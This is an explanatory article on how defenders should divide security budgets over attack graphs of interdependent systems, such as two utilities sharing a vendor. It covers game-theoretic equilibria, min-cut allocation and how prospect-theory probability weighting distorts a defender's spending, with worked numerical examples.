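# Security investment in interdependent systems modelled by attack graphs: game theory and behavioural bias

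## Step-by-step attacks, shared risk and security budgets

Security investment in interdependent systems is the problem of dividing a limited protection budget when a break-in at one point can lead to break-ins at others, and when different organisations own different points. Researchers model such a system as an attack graph, which maps the moves an intruder can make from one part to the next. They then use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out where each owner will spend and how well protected the whole system will be. Since the mid-2010s, a group centred on Purdue University has studied how the results change when the people making these decisions misjudge probabilities.

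### Two utilities and a shared vendor

*Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets* (Hota, Clements and colleagues) models two utilities that each run an industrial control system. In each system, a control network sends commands to remote terminal units, small field computers that operate equipment such as valves. The utilities have separate owners and budgets, but they share a corporate network and buy their terminal units from the same vendor. An intruder can start in the corporate network and pass through a buffer network, with a firewall on each side, to reach a control network and then the terminal units. An intruder can also start with the vendor, since a flaw in its equipment affects both utilities. *BASCPS* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020), a study of human bias in the defence of such systems, uses the same case and adds that an attack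 can spread from one utility to the other through either shared element.

In the attack graph of this case, each asset is a node. An edge runs from one asset to another if an intruder who holds the first can attack the second, and each edge has a probability that the attack succeeds. An extra node, the source, represents the intruder's starting point outside the system. A path is a chain of edges from the source to an asset, and the possible targets are the assets whose loss costs money. Hota and colleagues set the loss at 16 units of money for each terminal unit, 7 for each buffer network, and 5 for each control network and for the corporate network. They set the probability of a successful attack from a control network on its terminal units at 1 and let nobody defend that edge, because whoever holds the control network already controls the terminal units.

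In a stepping-stone attack, the intruder compromises intermediate assets one after another on the way to the target. The attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the step before it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first three steps of the corporate route each work with probability 0.9 and the last is certain to work. The intruder then reaches a terminal unit with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the vendor route works with probability 0.21, the intruder will choose the corporate route, and the vulnerability of the terminal unit, meaning the success probability of the best path to it, is 0.73. Spending money on the vendor route would not change that figure, but spending it on the first step, into the corporate network, would lower the figure for both utilities, whichever of them paid.

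### Where attack graphs came from

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder achieving their goal. Red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, drew these graphs by hand before anyone generated them by computer. Dacier's 1994 doctoral thesis used graphs of user privileges for much the same purpose, and Phillips and Swiler proposed a graph similar to the attack graph in 1998. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues added a method for producing the graph automatically. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint that paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

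The method came from model checking, a technique for testing whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Sheyner and colleagues described a network as a set of possible states and each kind of attack as a way of moving between them. The rule was that the intruder never gains administrator rights on a certain database host without setting off an alarm. An ordinary model checker returns only one violation, so they altered theirs to return all of them. This took about five seconds on a test network with two target hosts and four kinds of attack. When they added two hosts, four kinds of attack and some more weaknesses, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to generate.

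Those graphs grow so fast because each node is a state of the entire network. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no system had yet analysed more than 20 hosts, while a large enterprise might have 10,000 to 100,000. The investment literature mostly avoids this problem by giving each asset, or each step of an attack, a single node. The resulting graphs fit on a page but leave out a lot about how the attacks work.

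Security teams use attack graphs to see which machines an outsider could reach and to decide what to fix first. The graphs can also help them interpret alerts. Lippmann and Ingols describe systems that match incoming alerts to the edges of a graph, so that a sequence of alerts along one path shows up as a single attack in progress. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) is a thesis on the Microsoft service that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. It describes an approach in which each weakness gets a score for how easily an intruder could exploit it and whether it leads towards critical assets, and administrators patch in that order. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) combines an industrial plant's network layout with data on known weaknesses, and its test case is a design for water treatment plants.

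Sheyner and colleagues had already used their graph to compare two possible sensor purchases. With the detection rates they made up, the intruder had a 0.2 chance of taking the database host unnoticed. A sensor on the traffic between the two hosts cut that chance to 0.025, while a sensor on the database host cut it only to 0.16, so the better place for the sensor was one step before the target. They compared the sensors "other things being equal", but a security manager also has to consider what each one costs.

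### How much protection is worth buying

Control systems contain many old components, and Abdallah and colleagues observe that owners cannot improve all of them at once. Plant managers and security executives have to choose, because money spent on one firewall cannot be spent on anything else. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, study the simplest form of this choice, which is how much one firm should spend to protect one body of information.

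Their model, as Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it, starts from the probability *p* of an attack, the probability *v* that an attack succeeds under present protection, and the loss *ℓ* if it does. Without new spending the expected loss is *vpℓ*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the success probability from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

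(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) *pℓ* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar reduces *S* by less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop at the point where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of the two families of functions they studied is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b*, where *a* and *b* describe how productive the spending is. If the expected loss is $1 million, *b* is 1, and *a* is chosen so that spending $250,000 halves the success probability, that spending saves $500,000. A second $250,000 would cut the probability from a half to a third of its original value and save only about $167,000 more. The best amount to spend in this example is $250,000, a quarter of the expected loss.

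Gordon and Loeb proved that for this family and a second one, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it can be far lower. They also found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information. In the second family, this is because spending enough to make *az* equal to 1 squares the success probability, which lowers a vulnerability of 0.5 to 0.25 but a vulnerability of 0.99 only to 0.98.

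The 37% bound does not hold for every breach function, though people often quote it as a general rule. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that with other breach functions a firm may do best to spend half of the expected loss or more. In the central paper on the subject, *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) cite the exact condition for the bound, which is that the success probability must be log-convex in spending. Roughly, each further dollar must cut the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the last dollar did. The curve that they and Hota and colleagues use for the edges of an attack graph meets this condition, because every unit of money brings the same percentage cut.

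The original model is also static, so the firm makes its decision only once. In 2025, Callegaro and colleagues extended it to attacks that come in bursts, as they tend to after someone discovers a new weakness. In their version, each attack temporarily makes another more likely, protection goes out of date, and the firm can adjust its spending as attacks arrive. In their numerical tests, this responsive policy did significantly better than a fixed one, and better than one designed for attacks that arrive independently. They assume that the size of a loss doesn't depend on whether it falls within a burst, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

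All of this concerns a single firm protecting a single asset. On an attack graph, the total budget is usually fixed beforehand, and the defender has to decide which edges to spend it on. When two utility companies share the graph, where one should spend depends on what the other does.

### When one defender's spending changes another's risk

An invented example introduces the vocabulary. Two utilities, A and B, each face an expected loss of 20, and each has money for one security measure. A utility can strengthen its own firewall, which lowers its own expected loss by 5, or pay to check the shared vendor's equipment, which lowers both utilities' expected losses by 4 each. If both pay for vendor checks, the reductions add up to 8 for each utility. The table gives the remaining expected losses, A's first and B's second.

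| | B strengthens its firewall | B pays for vendor checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A strengthens its firewall** | 15, 15 | 11, 16 |
| **A pays for vendor checks** | 16, 11 | 12, 12 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the lowest cost, given what B has chosen. If B strengthens its firewall, A's cost is lower if it strengthens its own firewall too (15 against 16). The same is true if B pays for vendor checks (11 against 12). B's best response is also to strengthen its own firewall, whatever A chooses. So both strengthen their firewalls, and this is a Nash equilibrium because neither could lower its cost by changing only its own choice. It is a "pure" equilibrium because each side settles on one option rather than choosing at random.

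The equilibrium leaves a total expected loss of 30. A planner who controlled both budgets and wanted to minimise the total would pay for vendor checks twice, reducing it to 24, the social optimum. Both utilities reason correctly and have the probabilities right, but the gap arises because of an externality, an effect of one party's decision on another that the first party does not count. When A pays for a vendor check, B's expected loss falls by 4, but A ignores that benefit when deciding what to buy. Externalities also give firms a reason to free-ride, that is, to spend less and rely on their neighbours' protection.

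### Adding human judgement

Real decision-makers often misjudge probabilities in a consistent way. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the pattern in 1979 in prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. They also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The security models use only this last part, called probability weighting, usually with a formula that Drazen Prelec published in 1998. Abdallah and colleagues explain that the rest matters little in their setting because an attack either succeeds or fails. If the reference point is "no successful attack", feeling losses more strongly multiplies every loss by the same factor, so the best division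 of the budget stays the same.

Researchers combined attack graphs, the economics of shared risk and prospect theory in stages. *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting* (Hota and Sundaram, 2015) applied prospect theory to shared risk. Each node in its networks was a separate player whose risk depended on its own spending and that of its direct neighbours, and the model did not include attacks that move along a path. Hota and colleagues added attack paths in 2016 with the model of the two utilities, in which each defender guards many assets and spends on edges, but judges every probability correctly. They proved that a pure Nash equilibrium always exists. In their simulations, when the utilities had similar risks but unequal budgets, the total loss could be much larger than under a central planner.

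Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues introduced probability weighting to attack-graph models in *The Impacts of Behavioral Probability Weighting on Security Investments in Interdependent Systems*, presented at a control-engineering conference in July 2019. In their model, every defender can misjudge the probability that an attack succeeds on each edge. They showed that on some graphs such a defender spends money in the wrong places and leaves the target easier to reach, but that a biased defender can also make the other defenders safer. The longer 2020 paper added the Price of Behavioral Anarchy, which measures how much the whole system loses at equilibrium. In the same year, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues gave the problem to 145 students and found that they tended to put at least a little money on every edge, a habit that the probability-weighting model had not included.

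## From an attack graph to the best use of a budget

In 2016, Hota and colleagues showed how to compute the best way to divide a fixed budget among the edges of an attack graph, assuming that one defender protects the whole graph and judges every probability correctly. Later work uses their solution as a benchmark for biased defenders and for groups of defenders who each protect only part of a graph.

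### Building the cost function

Each edge has a baseline probability *p*₀ that an attack on that step succeeds if nobody spends anything on defending it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest estimating *p*₀ from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating published software weaknesses. CVSS rates the complexity of exploiting a weakness as low, medium or high, and an analyst can turn each level into a probability, for instance 0.9 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for high. CVSS covers only software, so a step such as tricking an employee into revealing a password needs an estimate from another source.

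If the defender spends *x* on an edge, its success probability falls to

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀ · exp(−*x*)

where exp(−*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. One unit of money leaves 37% of the baseline probability, two units leave 14% and three leave 5%. A unit is whatever sum achieves the first of these cuts, and it is the same sum on every edge. Hota and colleagues chose this curve because it has diminishing returns and keeps the problem tractable.

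An attack path's success probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this product equals the path's baseline probability times exp(−*X*), where *X* is the total money spent on the path. A unit of money therefore lowers the path's probability by the same amount whichever step it is spent on.

The attacker takes the path with the highest probability of success. In the earlier example, an intruder can reach the terminal unit with probability 0.73 through the corporate network or 0.21 through the vendor. If only this unit matters, the defender should spend all of the first 1.24 units of money on the corporate route, which lowers its probability to 0.21 as well. After that, the defender has to spend equally on both routes, because the attacker would switch to whichever one stayed at 0.21.

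The last step is to add up the assets. If losing asset *m* would cost *L*ₘ, the defender minimises

*C* = Σₘ *L*ₘ × (the highest success probability of any path to *m*)

This counts every asset as if a separate attacker had set out for it along the attacker's best path. Hota and colleagues justify this pessimism by arguing that defenders seldom know much about who will attack or how, so they prepare for the worst path to each asset. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) instead models a single attacker who follows one path to a final target and damages each asset along the way, so assets off that path add nothing to the loss.

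### Computing the best division

Hota and colleagues turn the problem into one about distances by defining the length of an edge as −log *p*. An edge that the attacker is sure to cross has length 0, and harder edges are longer. Because probabilities multiply along a path, lengths add up, and the attacker's best path is the shortest one. Each unit of spending makes an edge one unit longer, so the defender tries to lengthen the shortest paths to the assets that matter most.

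The problem is convex, which means that the expected loss under the average of two spending plans is never more than the average of their expected losses. The length of each path increases linearly with the money spent on it. The length of the shortest path is the minimum of several linear functions, so its graph can only bend downwards. Taking exp of minus that length gives a curve that can only bend upwards, and so does adding up such curves, each multiplied by a loss. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall, so a computer can start from any plan and keep improving it until no small change helps.

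To avoid listing every path, Hota and colleagues attach a number *y* to each node and let the computer choose these numbers together with the spending. The computer has to

minimise Σₘ *L*ₘ exp(−*y*ₘ)

on the conditions that *y* is 0 at the source, that spending stays within the budget, and that for every edge from a node *u* to a node *v*

*y*ᵥ − *y*ᵤ ≤ −log *p*₀ + *x*

where *p*₀ and *x* are the baseline and the spending for that edge. Adding up these conditions along any path to asset *m* shows that *y*ₘ cannot exceed the length of that path, and so cannot exceed the length of the shortest one. Larger values of *y*ₘ reduce the cost, so at the optimum *y*ₘ equals the shortest length, and exp(−*y*ₘ) is the vulnerability of the asset.

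This method needs one condition per edge rather than one per path, which can greatly reduce the work. For example, a chain of 20 diamonds, in each of which the attacker chooses between two branches of two steps, has 80 edges but more than a million paths.

A defender can also use the same conditions to find the cheapest way to keep each asset's risk below a chosen limit. The conditions also work for measures that protect a node instead of an edge. For example, if a defender keeps changing a server's network address, every edge into that server becomes longer by the same amount.

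### The min-cut rule

A min-cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal breaks every path from the source to the target. Abdallah and colleagues proved that if there is a single target and every path to it has the same baseline probability, it is optimal for a rational defender to divide the whole budget equally among the edges of a min-cut.

Let *B* be the budget and *N* the number of edges in the min-cut, and suppose for simplicity that all the baselines are 1. The proof uses Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory, which implies that the graph contains *N* paths from the source to the target that share no edges.

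No plan can reduce the target's vulnerability below exp(−*B*/*N*). The *N* paths share no edges, so each unit of money can protect at most one of them. Together they receive at most *B*, so at least one receives *B*/*N* or less, and an attacker who takes that path succeeds with probability at least exp(−*B*/*N*).

Spending equally on the edges of the min-cut reaches this limit. Every path crosses at least one of these edges, because otherwise removing the cut would leave that path open. With *B*/*N* on each edge of the cut, every path has at least *B*/*N* on it, so no attacker can do better than exp(−*B*/*N*).

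The rule still holds if the baselines are below 1 but have the same product on every path, because that product scales all the results equally. It can fail when the products differ, as with the terminal unit, where the first 1.24 units should all go to one route. It can also fail when there are several valuable assets, because money spent on an edge that leads to two of them protects both. In those cases the defender needs the full computation.

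There is often more than one best plan. Only the total investment on each path matters, so every way of dividing a budget along a simple chain of edges gives the same result. A rational defender can then choose among equally good plans on other grounds, such as which equipment is easiest to upgrade.

### A worked example

From the source *s*, an attacker can reach the target *t* through asset *a* or asset *b*. All baselines are 1, only *t* has any value, and the budget is 4. The min-cut has two edges, so the defender achieves the lowest vulnerability, exp(−2) or about 0.14, by spending 2 on each route. Spending 3 on one route and 1 on the other gives exp(−1), or about 0.37, because the attacker takes the weaker route. Two of the three units spent on the stronger route therefore do nothing to reduce the vulnerability.

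Adding an edge from *a* to *b* opens a third path, *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*. The table gives the vulnerability of *t* under five spending plans.

| Spending plan | Without edge *a*-*b* | With edge *a*-*b* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on *s*-*a*, 2 on *s*-*b* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 on *a*-*t*, 2 on *b*-*t* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 on each of the four original edges | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 on *a*-*t*, 2 on *s*-*b* | 0.14 | 1.00 |
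| 3 on *s*-*a*, 1 on *s*-*b* | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The best achievable figure stays at 0.14 because the min-cut still has two edges. But spending 2 on *a*-*t* and 2 on *s*-*b*, which used to be as good as any other plan, now leaves the path *s*-*a*-*b*-*t* undefended.

If the edge *a*-*b* had existed all along but was missing from the defender's map, the defender would have had no reason to avoid that plan. A defender who suspects that the map lacks some connections between inner assets would do better to spend either on all the edges that leave the source or on all the edges that enter the target, because no extra connection between *a* and *b* can bypass them.

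### How far the assumptions hold

Hota and colleagues assume that success on one edge is independent of success on the others. If an intruder has to pass two firewalls of the same make, and half of all intruders know how to break that product, the probability of passing both is 0.5, but the independence assumption gives 0.25. Abdallah and colleagues define each edge's probability as conditional on the intruder already holding the previous asset, so an analyst could correct the baseline probability by entering 1 for the second firewall. However, their model would still treat money spent on one firewall as having no effect on the other, whereas in practice a single patch might fix both.

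Abdallah and colleagues also assume that the defender detects and removes any attacker who fails at a step, so each attacker gets one attempt. If an attacker could try both routes in the example, with an independent 0.14 chance on each, the overall chance of success would be 0.25. With ten separate routes of the same strength it would be 0.77, but the vulnerability as the model defines it would still be 0.14. Bayesian attack graphs avoid this problem by calculating the probability that an intruder gains each asset by any route. This takes more computation. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms that need less time and memory than earlier ones.

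Errors in the probabilities can also misdirect spending. Suppose one route in the example has a baseline of 1 and the other a baseline of one third, about the gap between low and high complexity in the illustrative CVSS figures above. A defender who thinks the two are equal spends 2 on each and is left with a vulnerability of 0.14. The best division, 2.55 on the easier route and 1.45 on the harder one, gives 0.08. Hota and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different probabilities to represent attackers of different skill.

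The model lets the defender spend any amount on any edge, but many security measures must be bought whole. If each useful measure in the example cost 3 units, a defender with 4 could protect only one route, and the attacker would take the other with certainty. The problem would also no longer be convex, since the average of two allowed plans might include a fraction of a measure. Much of the earlier literature treats protection as all or nothing. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) lets the defender choose among distinct security configurations for each asset, each with its own costs and benefits. The defender picks at random, and the paper's method computes the best probabilities.

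Money may also buy more protection in some places than in others. Oruganti and colleagues use the curve *p*₀ · exp(−*κx*), where a higher *κ* means that each unit of money has more effect on that asset. (They let the defender spend on nodes rather than edges.) When *κ* is the same everywhere and an intruder has to take an outer asset before an inner one, perimeter defence is best, because money spent on the outer asset protects both. With different values of *κ*, the defender should spend on the inner asset as well if the loss from the outer asset is less than

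(*κ*(inner)/*κ*(outer) − 1) × the loss from the inner asset

Suppose the outer asset is worth 10, the inner one is worth 100, and money works twice as well on the inner one. The threshold is then 100, well above the outer asset's value of 10. If the baselines are 1 and the budget is 3, the best plan spends 1.15 on the inner asset and the rest on the outer one, leaving an expected loss of 3.1. Spending everything on the perimeter would leave 5.5. Oruganti and colleagues likewise found that their plan did better than perimeter defence in a case study of an industrial control system. In a study of a remote attack on a car, their results closely matched the countermeasures that security agencies recommend.

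The min-cut rule depends heavily on the exponential curve, even when money works equally well on every edge. Suppose the true success probability on each edge were instead exp(−√*x*), which falls very steeply with the first small investment and then flattens out. Suppose also that a single entry edge leads to both routes, so that this edge alone is the min-cut, and that the budget is still 4. Spending everything on the entry edge gives a vulnerability of exp(−2), or 0.14. Moving one unit off it and putting half a unit on the next edge of each route lowers the vulnerability to 0.09. With the ordinary exponential curve, the same move would raise it from 0.02 to 0.03.

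A rational defender may spend money on edges outside the min-cut if small sums are very effective. Defenders who misjudge probabilities spread their money in a similar way, so an observer who sees only the spending can't tell whether a defender is rational or misjudging probabilities.

### Larger graphs

Even an efficient method slows down as graphs grow. The formulation of Oruganti and colleagues has one condition for every path, and its computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of conditions. They therefore shrink the graph first by replacing a chain of assets, or a set of parallel ones, with a single equivalent asset. When their requirements for this replacement are met, it leaves the expected loss under the best plan unchanged.

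They use the smaller graphs to compare changes to the system itself, such as putting an encryption device in front of an asset or adding a Bluetooth connection that gives attackers another way in. The min-cut rule shows roughly how much an extra way in can increase vulnerability. In the two-route example, a third separate route would raise the lowest possible vulnerability from exp(−2) to exp(−4/3), or from 0.14 to 0.26.

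Other researchers divide the budget among assets according to their position in the graph. *PR-DRA* (Al-Eiadeh and Abdallah, 2025) ranks the assets with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, and gives each asset a share of the budget in proportion to its rank. The defender then spends that share in one of four places: on the edges into the asset, on its neighbours, on its "Markov blanket" (the nodes directly before and after it, plus any others that lead to the nodes after it), or on min-cut edges. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, searches for the paths that attackers are likely to take. The same researchers had already based an allocation method on a genetic algorithm in *GeniGraph* (2024).

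In tests on ten attack graphs, PR-DRA outperformed four well-known allocation methods in most cases. Al-Eiadeh and Abdallah acknowledge that PR-DRA isn't ready for production use and that PageRank can undervalue a critical asset that has few connections. In *CBDRA-IS*, Aleiadeh and Abdallah (2026) tried other measures of a node's importance, such as betweenness, which counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. They also averaged the rankings from the different measures. On 11 graphs, their methods outperformed four baselines in most cases: the spending of biased defenders, defence in depth (which spreads protection over successive layers), risk-based defence and min-cut allocation.

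A ranking method can beat min-cut allocation because the min-cut rule is only guaranteed to be best for a single target with equal baselines. But PR-DRA uses the same cost function as Abdallah and colleagues, so for one defender it cannot beat their convex programme, which finds the function's minimum. The four methods used for comparison in CBDRA-IS do not include that optimum, so the results show that the ranking methods improve on simpler rules but not how far they fall short of the optimum. Their main advantage would be speed on graphs too large for an exact solution.

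### Errors in the graph itself

All of these methods take the graph as given. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) lists the inputs needed by MulVAL, a well-known attack graph generator: security advisories, network and machine configurations, details of the users, how components interact, and the organisation's security policy. The paper also cites a warning that generators can produce unrealistic paths, for example by checking only whether one machine can reach another and simplifying how the applications on them are related.

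False paths in an attack graph waste money. If a map of the two-route example showed a third route that did not exist, the defender would split the budget three ways, and the vulnerability would be 0.26 instead of 0.14. A missing edge can increase vulnerability far more, as when omitting the edge *a*-*b* raised it to 1.

An analyst can allow for doubtful edges by including them with a low probability. *FASHION* (2019) points out that if an analyst starts with a complete graph, any change in the network amounts to a change in the probabilities. But doubt about whether an edge exists is different from difficulty in crossing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that *a*-*b* exists, and that an intruder who finds it can always cross it. If the defender enters 0.05 as its success probability, the risky plan in the table still appears to give 0.14, because the path through *a*-*b* looks worse to the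 attacker than the other two. But the intruder can see whether the edge is there. Under that plan, the intruder's chance is 1 if the edge exists and 0.14 if it doesn't, or 0.18 on average, while the first three plans in the table keep it at 0.14 either way. Letchford and Vorobeychik build uncertainty about the network's structure into the optimisation.

Language models can now draft attack graphs, but tests have found missing and mislabelled elements in them. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 draw graphs from the logs of five security exercises. The models took less than a minute per graph, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for human experts. The models' graphs included 70% to 90% of the key nodes in the experts' graphs, but often left out stages such as the attacker's early reconnaissance. In one exercise GPT-4o missed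 the main weakness, and in another Claude Sonnet 4 labelled parts of the exercise's final report as weaknesses. The models also produced a different graph on each run. The experts' graphs had only 7 to 14 nodes, and matching nodes are weak evidence that the edges are right.

In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models could reconstruct real attacks on cars. They supplied a database of 12,786 known software weaknesses and 140 incident reports, but withheld the material on the attack being reconstructed. After 320 runs on four attacks, they concluded that models can outline the broad stages of an attack, but that human experts have to work out the technical details.

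In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models rebuilt attack graphs from written descriptions, and the same four models graded them out of ten. The graphs scored about 9 for realistic attack paths but only about 7 for matching the structure of the true graph. Models are not ideal judges of their own work, but the gap matters when such a graph is used to divide a budget, because an expert could find every path in it plausible and still not notice that an edge like *a*-*b* was missing.

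## How misjudging probabilities changes a defender's spending

A biased defender has the same attack graph, losses and budget as the rational defender of the previous section, but misjudges how likely each step of an attack is to succeed. This does no harm on some graphs, but on others it leads the defender to move money away from the edges every attacker must cross, which makes the target easier to reach.

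### Prelec's weighting function

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed that people perceive a probability *p* as

*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*α*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. When *α* is 1, *w*(*p*) equals *p* and perception is correct. Lower values mean stronger distortion, as the table shows.

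| True probability | Perceived with *α* = 0.8 | Perceived with *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Whatever the value of *α*, people judge a probability of 1/*e* (about 0.37) correctly, overestimate smaller ones and underestimate larger ones. The curve is shallow in the middle and becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. When *α* is 0.5, a fall from 1 to 0.99 looks like a fall from 1 to 0.90, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 looks about half its actual size.

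Prelec wanted to explain a pattern Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 may also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. In both cases the larger prize comes with half the chance, but halving a certainty feels like a big sacrifice and halving a tiny chance does not. Prelec proved that the formula follows from a few conditions on such choices. As a check, he compared the crossing point of 0.37 with published estimates, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. Those estimates came from choices between gambles for money, so they support the general shape of the curve but don't show that people apply it to the steps of a cyberattack.

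### The perceived cost

Abdallah and colleagues apply the function to each edge separately and then multiply the results along each path. The biased defender therefore minimises

*C* = Σₘ *L*ₘ × (the highest product of *w*(*p*) along any path to *m*)

where *L*ₘ is again the loss if asset *m* falls. The true cost has the same form, with *p* in place of *w*(*p*).

In the previous section, the length of an edge is −ln *p*, and each unit of spending adds one unit of length. An edge of length *ℓ* looks *ℓ*^*α* long to a biased defender. If *α* is 0.5, an edge of length 4 looks only 2 long, while a path of four edges of length 1 looks 4 long in total. An attacker is equally likely to get through either, but the defender thinks the four lightly protected edges are much safer.

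A biased defender overestimates the effect of spending a small sum on an undefended edge that an attacker is certain to cross. Spending 0.01 on it lowers the true probability from 1 to 0.99, but the defender perceives a fall to 0.90. Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, trace this to the steepness of the weighting curve near 1, where an undefended edge starts. The defender judges the total effect of the first unit correctly, because it lowers the probability to 0.37, where perception is accurate. But most of that effect seems to the defender to come from the first small part of the unit. Each later unit also cuts the remaining probability by 63%, but the second appears to cut it by only 34% and the third by 27%.

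A computer can find the biased defender's best plan with almost the same programme as before. The condition for each edge becomes

*y*ᵥ − *y*ᵤ ≤ (−ln *p*₀ + *x*)^*α*

and the problem is still convex, because a power below 1 bends downwards. Abdallah and colleagues proved convexity for every success curve that is log-convex in spending, not only for the exponential one.

### A graph with two branches

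Abdallah and colleagues illustrate the bias with a graph in which an attacker moves from the source to asset *v*₁, takes one of two branches to *v*₄, and then moves to the target *v*₅. One branch runs through *v*₂ and the other through *v*₃, so each has two edges. Every attacker has to cross the first and last edges, each of which is a min-cut. Suppose all baselines are 1, only the target has any value (a loss of 1), and the budget is 6.

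A rational defender spends the whole budget on the shared edges, divided among them in any proportion. Every path then has 6 units on it, and the attacker succeeds with probability exp(−6), or about 0.0025.

Now suppose that the defender has an *α* of 0.5 and spends *s* on each shared edge and *b* on each of the four branch edges. Each path crosses two edges of each kind, so it looks 2√*s* + 2√*b* long. An extra unit of money on a shared edge lengthens both paths at a rate of 1/(2√*s*). On the branches, the defender has to split the unit between two parallel edges, because otherwise the attacker would take the other branch. Each path then grows at only half the rate 1/(2√*b*). The defender sees no reason to move money when the two rates are equal:

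1/(2√*s*) = ½ × 1/(2√*b*)

This gives *s* = 4*b*. Since the budget is 2*s* + 4*b* = 6, the defender spends 2 on each shared edge and 0.5 on each branch edge.

An attacker meets 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 5 units on the way to the target, because the sixth unit is on the branch that the attacker doesn't take. The true risk is therefore exp(−5), or 0.0067, which is 2.7 times the rational defender's. The table compares this plan with three others.

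| Spending plan | True risk | Perceived risk (*α* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on one shared edge | 0.0025 | 0.086 |
| 3 on each shared edge | 0.0025 | 0.031 |
| 2 on each shared edge, 0.5 on each branch edge | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 1 on each of the six edges | 0.0183 | 0.018 |

The defender overestimates the risk of the chosen plan by a factor of two, but overestimates the risk of the better plans by much more. The allocation is bad because the defender compares the plans wrongly, not because the defender has a general sense that the system is in danger.

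For other values of *α*, the defender spends 2^(1/(*α* − 1)) times as much on each branch edge as on each shared edge. If this ratio is *c* and the budget is *B*, the true risk is exp(−*B*(1 + *c*)/(1 + 2*c*)). (Abdallah and colleagues print a different formula for the true risk, which does not follow from their own allocations. It reappears in *MORSHED* and in Abdallah (2022), in *Effects of Behavioral Decision-Making in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Security Resource Allocation*. The correction changes the size of the harm but not the conclusion that the biased defender does worse.)

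A mild bias raises the true risk only slightly here. With *α* at 0.8 and a budget of 6, the biased defender spends only 0.09 on each branch edge, and the true risk is 1.2 times the rational defender's. As *α* approaches 0, spending on each branch edge approaches 0.75 and the ratio approaches 4.5. The ratio also grows with the budget, because a defender with a given *α* wastes the same share of any budget. With *α* at 0.5 that share is one sixth, so doubling the budget to 12 raises the ratio from 2.7 to 7.4, although the true risk itself falls.

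The harm also depends on the baselines. *MORSHED* claims that the same shift of money occurs with baselines other than 1, and that the shift is greater where the weighting curve is steeper. In this example, the shift can also disappear. With *α* at 0.5 and a budget of 6, the biased defender's risk is 2.4 times the rational defender's if every edge has a baseline of 0.9, and 1.6 times if every baseline is 0.6. If every baseline is 0.3, the biased defender spends everything on the shared edges and does no worse than a rational one. An edge that already stops most attackers is no longer on the steep part of the curve near 1, so spending a little there doesn't seem especially worthwhile. The bias therefore does the most damage in the paper's example, where every baseline is 1.

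### One best plan, away from the min-cut

Abdallah and colleagues proved that a biased defender always has exactly one best plan. If two different plans were tied for best, their average would put some money on every edge where they differ. Because a power below 1 is concave, each such edge looks longer under the average plan than the average of its two perceived lengths. If an attacker's best path to some asset crosses one of these edges, the average plan therefore looks better than both originals, so they cannot have been the best. Otherwise, the average plan has money on edges where it does no good, and moving that money to the attackers' best paths would again produce a better plan than the two originals.

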